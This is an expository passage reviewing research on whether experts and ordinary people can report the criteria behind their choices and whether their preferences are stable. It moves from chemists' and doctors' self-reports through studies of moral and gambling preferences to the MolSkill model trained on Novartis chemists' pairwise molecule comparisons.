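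The choice of fragments may have hidden other criteria. Before the study, Novartis had removed compounds that dissolved poorly or contained undesirable chemical groups. A chemist who always rejects such compounds would have had almost none to reject, and so could truthfully report a criterion that did not show in the selections.

A chemist who uses only one type of information can still follow a complicated rule, and could reasonably give a long answer when asked to describe it. Chemist 1 judged fragments mainly by their functional groups, small clusters of atoms with characteristic chemical behaviour. A hydroxyl group together with a tertiary amine counted in a fragment's favour, but not if the fragment also had certain atoms in an aromatic ring. Those atoms usually counted against a fragment, except when it also contained a carboxylic acid.

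Chemist 3's omission of size is harder to explain. The models could use either size or functional groups, and size predicted the selections better. This is evidence that size was not just a proxy for functional groups, even though larger fragments tend to have more of them and the instructions suggested checking whether a fragment had enough to bind to its target.

### Homes, films and schools

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports much more self-knowledge among ordinary people, based on five studies with 1,144 participants. In three of the studies, each person made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, each described by nine attributes in a table. Afterwards, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute.

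For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine stated weights and the nine inferred ones. The average was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which made a high correlation easy to get. Excluding everyone who relied on a single attribute, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

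The other two studies applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and tried to work out the weights, with a bonus for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the choosers' own. This is strong evidence that the choosers knew something the observers did not. They may have noticed how they were deciding, or relied on general knowledge about themselves, such as knowing that they dislike small homes. Morris and colleagues consider the second explanation less likely, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

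The result surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher value.

The specialists' guess was in line with earlier research. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) gives 0.40 to 0.70 as the typical range of correlations between weights measured in different ways. In the paper's four studies, about 1,600 people each made 14 choices among sets of three imaginary high schools. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute, such as the graduation rate. These stated weights had average correlations of 0.47 to 0.54 with the weights inferred from people's choices. The two sets of weights favoured different schools in 16% to 21% of choices.

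Even someone with perfect self-knowledge would not reach a correlation of 1 on this test, because 14 choices give only a rough estimate of the weights. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who followed their stated weights exactly, and found average correlations of 0.69 to 0.79. Real participants scored well below that range. The simulated people never made mistakes, so the highest score a real person could reach must be lower, and some of the gap may be response noise.

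### Why the studies disagree

Part of the conflict comes from how the researchers calculated their correlations. Morris and colleagues compared one person's weights across attributes. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and compared people. The two methods can give opposite results, as with these three imaginary reviewers:

| | True weights: novelty, feasibility, length | Stated weights | Correlation within the reviewer |
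|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 60, 35, 5 | 50, 45, 5 | 0.93 |
| Reviewer 2 | 55, 40, 5 | 55, 40, 5 | 1.00 |
| Reviewer 3 | 50, 45, 5 | 60, 35, 5 | 0.93 |

The average correlation within a reviewer is about 0.95, mostly because all the reviewers know that a proposal's length hardly matters. Across reviewers, the correlation for novelty is −1, because the reviewer who cares most about it claims to care least. Within-reviewer correlations therefore give people credit for knowing what nearly everyone knows. Morris's observers had that common knowledge too, so it can't explain why the choosers outperformed them. But it does mean that the results for homes (0.80) and schools (about 0.5) differ less than they seem to.

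The number of criteria an expert reports can also differ from the number needed to predict her choices. Suppose a reviewer gives two criteria weights of 45 and 31, and six others a weight of 4 each. She would be right to report eight criteria, but a model using only the two largest would predict her choices nearly as well as one using all eight. Comparing the two counts would suggest poor self-knowledge even if she could state every weight exactly. This may explain some of the chemists' extra criteria, though not chemist 3's failure to mention size.

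The studies also differed in who took part, what they saw and how they reported:

| Study | Participants | Options | What participants saw | How they reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic | 2 stockbrokers | Invented companies | 11 labelled factors | Divided 100 points |
| Evans and colleagues | 35 doctors | Invented patients | 13 labelled facts | Rated each fact from 0 to 10 |
| Kutchukian and colleagues | 19 chemists | Real molecules | A drawing and two numbers | Open and closed questions |
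| Cash and Oppenheimer | About 1,600 members of the public | Invented schools | 7 or 8 labelled attributes | Percentages and ratings |
| Morris and colleagues | 723 members of the public, plus observers | Invented homes, real films | 9 labelled attributes | Ratings and checkboxes |

Expertise might make people less aware of their criteria. Kutchukian and colleagues suggest that novices, who have to judge slowly and deliberately, may be better able to report what influenced them. None of these studies gave experts and laypeople the same task, so none tests this directly. In the school studies, parents of teenagers did about as well as a mixed sample, with averages of 0.54 and 0.52, but parents are not experts in the way chemists are. Apart from any difference in awareness, experts may be at a disadvantage because they have learned how they ought to decide and can mistake that for how they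 do decide. Most people choosing a home have not been taught how to make that decision.

Labels probably help people report their criteria. A criterion must be easier to report when its name has been on the screen for 100 choices than when it is one of many things to notice in a drawing. Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of attributes that are not stated explicitly, and note that most real choices aren't presented in tables. But labels can't be the whole explanation, because the doctors had all 13 facts in front of them and still overstated how much they used them.

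The doctors' interview may have encouraged them to list many criteria. An interviewer who asks about family history implies that it could matter, and a doctor who rates it 7 doesn't have to take points away from anything else. The stockbrokers, by contrast, had to divide a fixed total. Cash and Oppenheimer tried both formats. Percentages, which force trade-offs, correlated 0.47 to 0.54 with the inferred weights, while separate importance ratings correlated 0.35 to 0.40. Percentages did better in every study, but the difference was not statistically significant in any one of them. The format of the question is therefore a plausible reason for long lists of criteria, though it can't explain why someone would leave out an important one.

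When cues are correlated, a regression can miss a criterion, and this is likely to be a problem with real molecules. Correlated cues may also explain why people did worse with films than with homes, since a film with good acting probably tends to have good dialogue too. They can't explain the doctors' results, because the 13 facts were nearly independent.

Researchers may also have assumed the wrong decision rule. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of participants weighed and added the attributes the way studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed people did. The others used shortcuts, such as relying on one attribute or noting only which option was better on each. Suppose a reviewer uses the second shortcut and counts novelty and feasibility equally. If proposals typically differ three times as much in novelty as in feasibility, a weighted sum fitted to her choices would give a point of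 feasibility about three times the weight of a point of novelty, and her accurate report of equal weights would look wrong. This may have made people in the older studies seem less self-aware than they were. It is a weaker explanation for the chemists, because both kinds of model could represent complicated rules and still used only one or two types of information.

### Which side is wrong

Suppose a reviewer says she values novelty and feasibility equally, but a model of her choices puts 80% of the weight on novelty. The disagreement alone does not show whether her statement or the model is wrong.

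The expert may be wrong about her own reasons, as the people choosing stockings were. The researchers in that case could be confident of this without relying on a model, because they knew the pairs were identical and so quality could not have been the reason for the preference. But proposals or molecules do differ, and usually the only evidence against the expert's account is the model.

The model may instead be wrong, for example because she treats feasibility as a minimum standard and nearly every proposal in that round met it.

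It is also possible that the model describes her choices correctly and she describes her values correctly. She may believe that feasibility deserves half the weight and intend to give it that much, but get carried away by exciting ideas. If she saw the model, she might say that her choices were mistaken. Her stated criteria would then be better evidence for reflective recovery than her choices.

These readings are easy to confuse, as Cash and Oppenheimer's conclusions show. When they warn that parents may choose schools that don't match their priorities, they treat the stated weights as the real priorities and the choices as mistakes. When they warn that policymakers who trust what parents tell them may improve the wrong things, they treat the choices as the better guide to what parents want. Both warnings are reasonable, but they conflict for any one parent and attribute, and the correlation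 between stated and inferred weights can't establish which applies.

The wording of the question matters for the same reason. "How much did this affect your decisions?" is about past behaviour, while "How important is this to you?" is about values. A doctor could truthfully answer that family history had little effect on their decisions but is very important to them. Evans and colleagues asked about influence on the decisions just made, which makes it more likely that the doctors were simply mistaken. But a doctor who believes that family history should count may find it hard to separate the two questions.

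Even when an expert's stated criteria match the fitted model, what the expert values may remain unclear. More than half the doctors said they were less likely to prescribe for smokers, and the inferred weights confirmed this for a third. Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, so this could look like a bias. Some doctors defended the policy, saying that withholding the drug gave them a way to get patients to quit, or that there was little point in treating cholesterol while the greater danger remained. Others asked why they should help people who would not help themselves. The same negative weight could therefore come from a medical strategy in one doctor and from moral disapproval in another. Asking experts to judge the fitted model can reveal such differences.

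### Language models with known weights

In all these studies, researchers had to infer people's true weights from their choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) partly avoided this problem in *Self-Interpretability* by setting the weights themselves. They trained two language models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary characters. Each character had five randomly drawn weights and always chose the option with the higher weighted sum. One character, called Macbeth, chose between condos using weights for attributes such as ceiling height. The training examples included the choices but not the weights.

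The researchers had the trained models make new choices for the characters. The weights inferred from these choices correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the ones the researchers had set, so both models had largely learned the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to state the weights without making a choice. The stated weights correlated with those inferred from the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For versions without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models' answers could not have come from common sense about condos.

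Several explanations for the human results don't apply here. The models learned from choices that followed a weighted sum, every attribute had a label, and the weights were random, so no textbook could have contained them. The stated weights still fell well short of the inferred ones. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers knew which weights they had tried to instil but had to estimate the ones the models actually used.

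The reports became more accurate after Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for half the characters. When the models were tested on the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Correlations also rose for new characters whose preferences the researchers had never set, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models were introspecting, since training on the choices may also have given them a tendency to state matching weights.

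A human expert could get similar practice only if someone already knew her weights. A researcher who used the inferred weights as the correct answers would be teaching her to agree with the model, even if the model was wrong.

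## Do experts give the same answer twice?

Fitting a weight to the reviewer's choices makes sense only if she would make much the same choices next week. Hoffman's judges gave nearly the same answers when they saw the same cases again, while the Novartis chemists were much less consistent. But when a case is repeated only once, we can't tell whether a changed answer was a mistake or the choice was close.

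In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions up to twenty times. In the larger of their two studies, 52 participants chose which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. This table describes four of the six. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work after the transplant.

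| First patient | Second patient | Chose the first | Answers that matched a person's usual one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 20 years, 2 dependents, 5 years waiting | Gains 5 years, 0 dependents, 3 years waiting | 99% | 99% |
| Gains 25 years, 2 dependents, 5 years waiting | Gains 20 years, 1 dependent, 7 years waiting | 63% | 86% |
| Gains 10 years, 1 dependent, 5 years waiting | Gains 20 years, 0 dependents, 3 years waiting | 53% | 86% |
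| Gains 5 years, 0 dependents, 7 years waiting | Gains 10 years, 2 dependents, 3 years waiting | 72% | 88% |

The last column makes people look more consistent than they were. Someone who gives her usual answer 90% of the time will give the same answer on two occasions only 82% of the time. The averages and spreads in the study imply retest agreement of about 80% on the three divisive pairs. Of the 52 people, 47 changed their answer to at least one of the six pairs.

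The participants were members of the public recruited online, not doctors or patients. Boerstler and colleagues accept that people with a stake in the decision might answer differently. Transplant specialists could well be more consistent, since they have seen such cases before, but the study didn't test this.

Boerstler and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry weights to each person's answers and found that people changed their answers most on the pairs their own weights put closest to a tie. Haste does not seem to explain the changes. On the divisive pairs, people took a median of 8 seconds over answers that departed from their usual one and 6 seconds over the rest. A pop-up asked them to confirm every choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time, so they weren't noticing slips. The number of features to compare doesn't explain the changes either, since the patients in the first row differ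 on all five and almost nobody wavered.

That last result is partly circular, because the fitted weights drew on the same answers, and a person who keeps switching on a pair will pull its estimated gap towards zero. A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), avoided this by estimating each person's weights without the repeated pairs. Among the 404 people analysed, all of whom had completed at least three sessions, answers to harder pairs were still less stable. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average.

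If the reviewer were inconsistent only when two options were nearly tied, the inconsistency would do little harm. A Bradley–Terry model allows for varying choices near a tie, and more comparisons would average out the variation.

### Noise or a change of mind

A longer record does not help if a person's weights are changing. To test for this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. If a person's weights are fixed and her errors are random, the model from her first session should agree as closely with her fifth session's model as with her second's. Instead, agreement fell as the time between sessions grew. Some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others changed in no clear direction.

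In an earlier, related comparison by Boerstler and colleagues, models of one person's different sessions agreed on 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people and 89% for models of a simulated chooser that always followed the same rule. They took the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide. But the simulated chooser never made mistakes, and mistakes alone would lower the agreement between two models fitted to 60 answers each. The decline over time is harder to explain by constant noise, but people growing bored and careless in later sessions could also cause it. Most of the 1,410 people who started the follow-up dropped out or failed attention checks before completing three valid sessions.

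Even a real change can make the record better or worse, and the choices look the same either way. A reviewer might drop a criterion because she has thought about it, which improves the record, or because she is tired, which makes it worse.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public and asked them to explain their choices between patients. The choices included two of the divisive pairs from the kidney study. On the pair in the third row of the table, 12 chose the first patient. One interviewee admitted to being undecided, then chose by years of life. Another felt that the pros and cons cancelled out and chose by time on the waiting list.

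Half of the interviewees used thresholds or other rules that no fixed weight per unit can represent. One counted dependents only as present or absent, because losing a parent seemed as terrible for one child as for two. Many said weighing the features was closest to what they did, but they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. Four changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature mattered. One had dismissed working hours as irrelevant, but after getting stuck on a hard comparison began treating working hours as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

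The interviewers' requests for reasons may have caused some of these changes. Still, this person was plainly not applying weights they had already settled on. Keswani and colleagues describe the process as constructing a preference.

### When the form of the question changes the answer

The strongest case that people construct their preferences comes from gambling experiments. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets such as these:

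- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safe bet over the long shot, but when Lichtenstein and Slovic asked them to price each bet separately, they often priced the long shot higher. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. A person with one utility function should not prefer the safe bet when choosing and the long shot when pricing. The usual explanation is that people focus on the prize when setting a price, because both are in dollars, and on the odds when choosing.

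The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to show that preference reversals had no bearing on economics. They suspected, for instance, that people had been careless because nothing was at stake, so they let some participants play for real money. Reversals became more common. Among people who chose the safe bet, 70% priced the long shot higher when playing for real money, compared with 56% when nothing was at stake. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, happened only about one time in eight. Random error would not be so lopsided, so averaging repeated answers would not remove the pattern.

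These results are stronger evidence that choices and prices measure different things than that choices are inconsistent. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attributed only about a tenth of reversals to circular preferences and most of the rest to overpricing of the long shot. The reviewer's pairwise choices may therefore be entirely consistent. But if she scored the same proposals out of ten, a statistician might recover a different function, also consistent, and would have no obvious reason to call either one hers.

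Researchers who judge research have the same trouble. For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Nuño Sempere asked six people to value 15 pieces of research, from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. All six were members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. An app showed them two works at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other.

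The six researchers ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed enormously about their relative values. One valued the best work at about a hundred thousand times the worst, and another at about four trillion times. They also contradicted themselves. One rated a work at twice the value of a second, the second at 100 times a third, and the third at twice a fourth. That makes the first worth 400 times the fourth, but when he compared the two directly, he put it at 33 times. His answers would have looked consistent if the app had only asked which work was better. The experiment also could not have found circular rankings, because the way the app sorted the works ruled them out.

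The researchers had spent only an hour or two on the task, and Sempere thought that more time would have helped. In a follow-up, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), he had researchers value nine of the funder's grants twice, once with the app and once with a tree of comparisons. In the tree, they compared each grant with a typical grant of its kind, and the typical grants with a year's work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Each answer was a range that the researcher was 90% sure contained the true value. In many cases, a researcher's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap.

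After the group talked for an hour, their estimates mostly overlapped, partly because some of the ranges were very wide (one ran from 0.1 to 1,000). Sempere considers the agreement only weak evidence of accuracy, because people also converge when they defer to each other.

His participants were estimating how much difference each grant had made, which depends on facts as much as values. Two people with identical values could disagree by a factor of a thousand if one believed that a paper had changed a field and the other believed that nobody had read it. Some of the instability must come from this kind of ignorance, which more information about the grants would fix. But a researcher knows the same facts about a grant whether she uses an app or a tree, so ignorance can't be the only reason her two ranges didn't overlap, unless each method brought different facts to mind.

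### Circular choices

Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) tested whether people's preferences are transitive. He used five gambles, running from a 7 in 24 chance of $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4, with each step raising the chance by 1 in 24 and cutting the prize by 25 cents. Tversky drew the chances as slices of a circle, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Participants tended to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better chance when comparing the two ends of the series, where the difference in odds was obvious, so their choices formed a cycle.

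One of the people interviewed about kidneys gave a rule that would do exactly this. It was to go by years of life, and to look at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within four years, and consider three patients:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 |
| Y | 13 | 1 |
| Z | 16 | 0 |

X ranks above Y on dependents, and Y ranks above Z on dependents. But Z ranks above X, because the six-year gap between them is too large to count as close. The rule is sensible and easy to state, but no utility function can represent it because these rankings form a cycle.

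Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that most of the evidence for circular preferences had a simpler explanation. A person may have a transitive ranking at every moment, but not always the same one. Imagine a reviewer who ranks three proposals X, Y, Z a third of the time, Y, Z, X another third, and Z, X, Y the rest. She picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a circle even though each of her rankings is transitive. The majority votes of a panel can form a circle in the same way, even when every member is consistent.

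This idea can be tested. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in the circle, so if the choices come from shifting rankings, the three percentages can't add up to more than 200. The reviewer's add up to exactly 200. If someone made each choice 90% of the time, the total would be 270, which no mixture of rankings could produce. Regenwetter and his colleagues reanalyzed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the results thought to show circular preferences were consistent with shifting rankings. The test is lenient with three options, where two-thirds of all possible sets of percentages pass, but much stricter with five.

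The reply is convincing against Tversky. He had picked his eight participants from a group of 18 because they had tended towards circular choices in a trial run, so even at face value his result said little about people in general. The reply is less convincing against preference reversals, which are not mainly about circularity. It also saves transitivity only by giving up the single fixed ranking, so a statistician can recover only a collection of utility functions and how often each one applies. If the reviewer's rankings stay close to a central one, it is reasonable to call that one her preference, but rankings as scattered as those in the example have no centre.

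### Does one formula fit most people?

A person can have a stable utility function that simply isn't the one in the model. Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, tested this with public budgets in Israel. Participants first stated their ideal division of a budget and then chose between pairs of imperfect ones. Theorists have proposed several formulas for such choices, and these can point in different directions. Take a voter whose ideal is 50% for one department, 30% for another and 20% for a third:

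| Budget on offer | Sum of the gaps from the ideal | Straight-line distance from the ideal | Worst-funded department, as a share of its ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41, 30, 29 | **18** | 12.7 | 82% |
| 43, 40, 17 | 20 | **12.6** | 85% |
| 43, 26, 31 | 22 | 13.6 | **86%** |

The researchers ran 82 polls and kept 1,778 sets of answers after attention checks. Ten of the polls each compared two of five formulas, and each formula leads to a different budget. Each formula had at least one such poll in which fewer than a quarter of participants followed it at least 90% of the time. One reason is that the distance formulas treat cuts and increases of the same size as equally bad, and treat all departments alike. Fewer than 10% of participants came close to doing both.

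Looser descriptions fit the answers far better. Almost 90% of participants answered as if moving a budget straight towards their ideal always improved it. This is partly because a loose description is hard to contradict, but it also suggests that these participants had orderly preferences of some kind, which the formulas described badly. A statistician who assumes that the reviewer's preferences follow a weighted sum also risks choosing a formula that doesn't fit.

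In *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, Banavar and Bansak (2026) let the decision rule vary from person to person. About 3,800 Americans made 30 choices in each of three areas: which immigrant to admit, which Senate candidate to vote for and which climate policy to adopt. The researchers then used a statistical model to identify which of four strategies best explained each person's choices in each area. The strategies were a weighted sum, a count of the features in each option's favour, guessing, and "Take the Best", which uses only the most important feature on which the options differ.

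Take the Best was the most common rule. In the first experiment, when the two options differed on every feature, it accounted for 54% of classifications and the weighted sum for 30%. When some features were tied, the figures were 45% and 40%. Asking people to rate each option as well as choose also made Take the Best less common. So the design of the questionnaire affects which rule people appear to use, as well as the weights they appear to give each feature.

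At least two-thirds of the people in that experiment changed strategy from one area to another. Some of these changes are probably classification errors. In simulations with 10% random mistakes, the method correctly identified 89% of people who used one of the two shortcuts and about 72% of those who used a weighted sum with balanced weights. If its errors in the three areas are independent, roughly 30% of the first group and 60% of the second would seem to switch even if nobody did. Because most people used a shortcut, these errors would still leave much of the switching unexplained.

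Choices alone don't always show which strategy a person used. A weighted sum in which one feature outweighs all the others together gives the same answers as Take the Best, much as adding up points could have reproduced the bail decisions of the London courts. Banavar and Bansak therefore looked at how long people took. People classified as using Take the Best answered faster than those classified as using a weighted sum, and only their response times clearly changed when some features were tied, as one would expect if they looked for the first difference and stopped. The distinction hardly matters for predicting choices, but structural recovery depends on it.

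### Letting the expert say "undecided"

A forced choice also hides how difficult the decision was. If a reviewer puts a weight of 0.6 on novelty and 0.4 on feasibility, a proposal with novelty 10 and feasibility 0 has the same utility as one with novelty 4 and feasibility 9. The first is ahead by 3.6 points of utility on novelty and behind by 3.6 on feasibility. A proposal that scores 5 on both also has the same utility as one with novelty 5.2 and feasibility 4.7, but here the differences that cancel are only 0.12 points. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a 50% chance of choosing either proposal in both pairs, although the reviewer may find the first choice agonising and the second trivial.

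Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish conflict from indifference by adding up the evidence on each side separately. If both totals are large and similar, the person is in conflict, as she might be when choosing between saving her mother and saving a thousand strangers. If both are small, she is indifferent.

Someone who is torn but has to answer may fall back on a habit. The reviewer might always pick the safer proposal in such cases, which would raise the model's estimate of the weight she puts on feasibility. Flanigan and Si simulated people who settled such cases by a shortcut, a bias or a coin toss, while the learning method assumed ordinary noise. This distorted what the method learned, greatly on some measures and modestly on others.

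When the simulated people could report that they were undecided, the method needed considerably fewer questions. One "undecided" can be as informative as several ordinary answers, because it gives the weight w both an upper and a lower bound. For example, J has novelty 8 and feasibility 2, and K has novelty 5 and feasibility 6, so their utilities differ by 7w − 4. If the reviewer never makes mistakes and chooses J, the statistician learns only that w is above 0.57. But if she says "undecided" whenever two utilities are within half a point of each other, the statistician learns from that answer that w is between 0.50 and 0.64. The method still benefited when people used a single answer for both conflict and indifference.

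The gain depends on why a reviewer answers "undecided." A busy reviewer might also choose it to avoid reading two long proposals, and the statistician would then wrongly infer that she rated them nearly equal. The statistician would also have to estimate the half-point threshold. Still, people do seem to be undecided at times. Flanigan and Si went back to the 20 kidney interviews and found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of them. In an earlier kidney experiment by McElfresh and colleagues, participants who were given an "undecided" option often used it.

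### Priorities that no single pair can show

Flanigan and Si also object that people can have preferences about a whole set of decisions. This objection would apply even to an expert who was never undecided and never changed her mind. A funder may want to support several fields, or to avoid giving everything to the same few universities. Whether the next grant should go to physics or biology then depends on where the other grants went, and a question about two proposals doesn't include that information.

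Their simplest example also applies to research funding. The reviewer has two grants to give, and for each one she must choose between a physicist and a biologist. She puts 90% of the weight on funding both fields and 10% on favouring physics, her own field. When asked about the first grant alone, she has to guess who will get the second. If it goes to the biologist, she should choose the physicist now for balance, and if it goes to the physicist, she should choose the biologist. These two possibilities cancel out, so her slight preference for physics decides her answer. A model fitted to her answers would put all the weight on physics and give physics both grants. By her own standards, that outcome scores 0.10 out of 1, while one grant each would score 0.95.

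Flanigan and Si prove that when the cancellation is exact, no number of such comparisons can reveal the weight of the hidden priority. Someone with the priority gives the same answers as someone without it, except that one may answer more consistently than the other.

When the cancellation is only partial, the priority still affects the answers, but a standard model can infer it incorrectly. Suppose the reviewer's one aim is to give 55% of the grants to physics and 45% to biology. Giving both grants to biology would miss her target by more than giving both to physics, so on balance she leans towards physics each time she is asked, and the model again gives all the grants to physics.

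The proof assumes that she treats every possible outcome for the other grant alike. A real reviewer may favour biology because she knows it usually loses. Her answers would then partly reflect her concern for balance, but the model would represent this as a preference for biology and would continue to favour biology after the imbalance had gone.

Asking her to compare whole sets of grants would reveal the priority. She would say at once that she prefers one physicist and one biologist to two physicists. But there are about 848 million ways to choose ten proposals out of forty, and each comparison would mean reading up to twenty proposals. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities first, then using those priorities to interpret their choices. That would help with a concern for balance, which most people can put into words, but any mistakes experts make about their own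 criteria would carry over into the interpretation.

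## A model trained on medicinal chemists' choices

Medicinal chemists decide which molecules a drug company makes and tests next, relying partly on an intuition that is hard to write down as rules. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) tried to fit a utility function to this intuition. Over several months, 35 chemists at Novartis compared more than 5,000 pairs of molecules. The researchers, from Novartis and Microsoft, used the answers to train MolSkill, a neural network that gives any molecule a score. Kutchukian and colleagues had run their earlier study of self-reports at Novartis too. Other groups have since reused the MolSkill study's data.

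### A deliberately vague question

The researchers asked the chemists to imagine an early virtual screening campaign, in which a computer has picked out candidate molecules for an ordinary oral small-molecule drug. The chemists chose which of two molecules they would rather follow up. The researchers deliberately left the criteria open because they wanted a quick reaction, which could reflect how drug-like a molecule looked, how hard it would be to make, or anything else about the pair. In a real project, chemists would usually also have data on a molecule's activity and on how the body handles it.

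A vague question makes disagreements hard to interpret. Two chemists with the same priorities could answer differently because one was thinking about toxicity and the other about ease of synthesis.

The molecules came from ChEMBL, a public database drawn from the medicinal chemistry literature. The researchers removed very light, very heavy and clearly un-drug-like molecules. After a first trial round, the chemists complained about "plague vs. cholera" pairs, in which both molecules contained groups known to be toxic. The researchers then removed every molecule that failed Novartis's standard filters for problematic groups, leaving about 1.8 million. The main data therefore can't show how strongly chemists object to the molecules those filters catch.

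### How often the chemists agreed

In each of two trial rounds, every participant judged the same 200 pairs. Another 20 pairs were repeats, with the order and the position on the screen changed. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two chemists who choose at random between left and right agree on half the pairs. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.40. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The percentages in this table assume that chance agreement is 50%:

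| | First round (9 chemists) | Second round (14 chemists) |
|---|---|---|
| Different chemists, same pair: kappa | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Implied share of matching answers | 70% | 66% |
| Same chemist, same pair again: kappa | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Implied share of matching answers | 80% | 80% |

Choung and colleagues also list each chemist's retest agreement as a percentage. These percentages average about 90%, but a kappa of 0.6 implies 80% if chance agreement is 50%. The two would be consistent if the calculation had counted both showings of each repeated pair, so that the first showing always agreed with itself. The 80% figure is the safer estimate.

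If the chemists all had the same utility function and differed only through random slips, two chemists would agree as often as one chemist agrees with herself. Different chemists agreed less often than that, so some of the disagreement probably reflects different preferences. But the repeated questions came within a single round, and a chemist who remembered her first answer would look more consistent than she was. The individual figures are also rough. One chemist gave the same answer to every repeated question in both rounds, while another's kappa fell from 0.49 in the first round to 0.16 in the second, each based on only about 20 repeats.

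Choung and colleagues report better agreement than earlier studies in which chemists rated molecules or filtered long lists. They credit this partly to the comparison format, which weakens anchoring. That is plausible, but the earlier studies used different molecules and questions, so the format may not be the reason.

### Training on 5,000 pairs

MolSkill takes a description of one molecule and outputs a single score. The description contains counts of the molecule's small substructures and standard calculated properties. As in the networks described earlier, predictions depend only on the difference between two molecules' scores, so the researchers added a slight penalty on large scores to keep them centred on zero. By MolSkill's convention, lower scores are better.

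The researchers showed each pair in the main rounds to only one chemist and treated all 35 chemists as a single source of answers, which they justified by the agreement in the trial rounds. Scoring each molecule by how often it won would have been simpler, but it would have required many comparisons of the same molecule, leaving time for far fewer molecules. Because only one chemist saw each pair, nobody can tell whether a surprising answer was a slip or a different preference. The fitted scores also have the usual problems of pooling different people's answers.

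After every 1,000 answers, the researchers chose new pairs for which the network's predictions were least certain. To measure this uncertainty, they scored both molecules in each candidate pair 100 times, each time with a random fifth of the network's internal units switched off. They prioritized pairs where the gap between the two scores varied widely across these runs. To keep the questions diverse, they allowed at most one comparison per batch between any two clusters of similar molecules.

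This rule does not always pick the most informative question. If the estimated gap varied between 3 and 7, for example, its sign would never change, so the network would already predict the chemist's choice with near certainty.

The researchers measured how well the network predicted the chemists' choices using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For each pair, the network's preference for the left molecule is that molecule's score minus the right molecule's score. AUROC is the chance that this difference is larger in a pair where a chemist chose the left molecule than in a pair where a chemist chose the right one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

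The researchers repeatedly trained the network on four fifths of the answers and tested it on the rest. AUROC rose from about 0.60 with 1,000 pairs to above 0.74 with 5,000, and had not levelled off. They also tested the network on the trial rounds, whose answers they never used for training. AUROC on this second test rose over the first three batches and then stayed near 0.75. Choung and colleagues suggest that the trial rounds contained too few pairs to reveal further gains. But each new batch changed the mix of questions in the first test, while the trial pairs stayed the same, so it isn't clear that more answers of the same kind would have helped much.

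An AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to predicting about 68% of choices correctly, if the predicted leads in the two kinds of pair follow normal distributions with the same spread. Different chemists gave the same answer to the trial pairs 66% to 70% of the time, so MolSkill seems to predict a chemist's choice about as well as a colleague's choice would. This is good evidence of predictive recovery for the group, within the range of molecules that the chemists saw.

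### Language models on the same pairs

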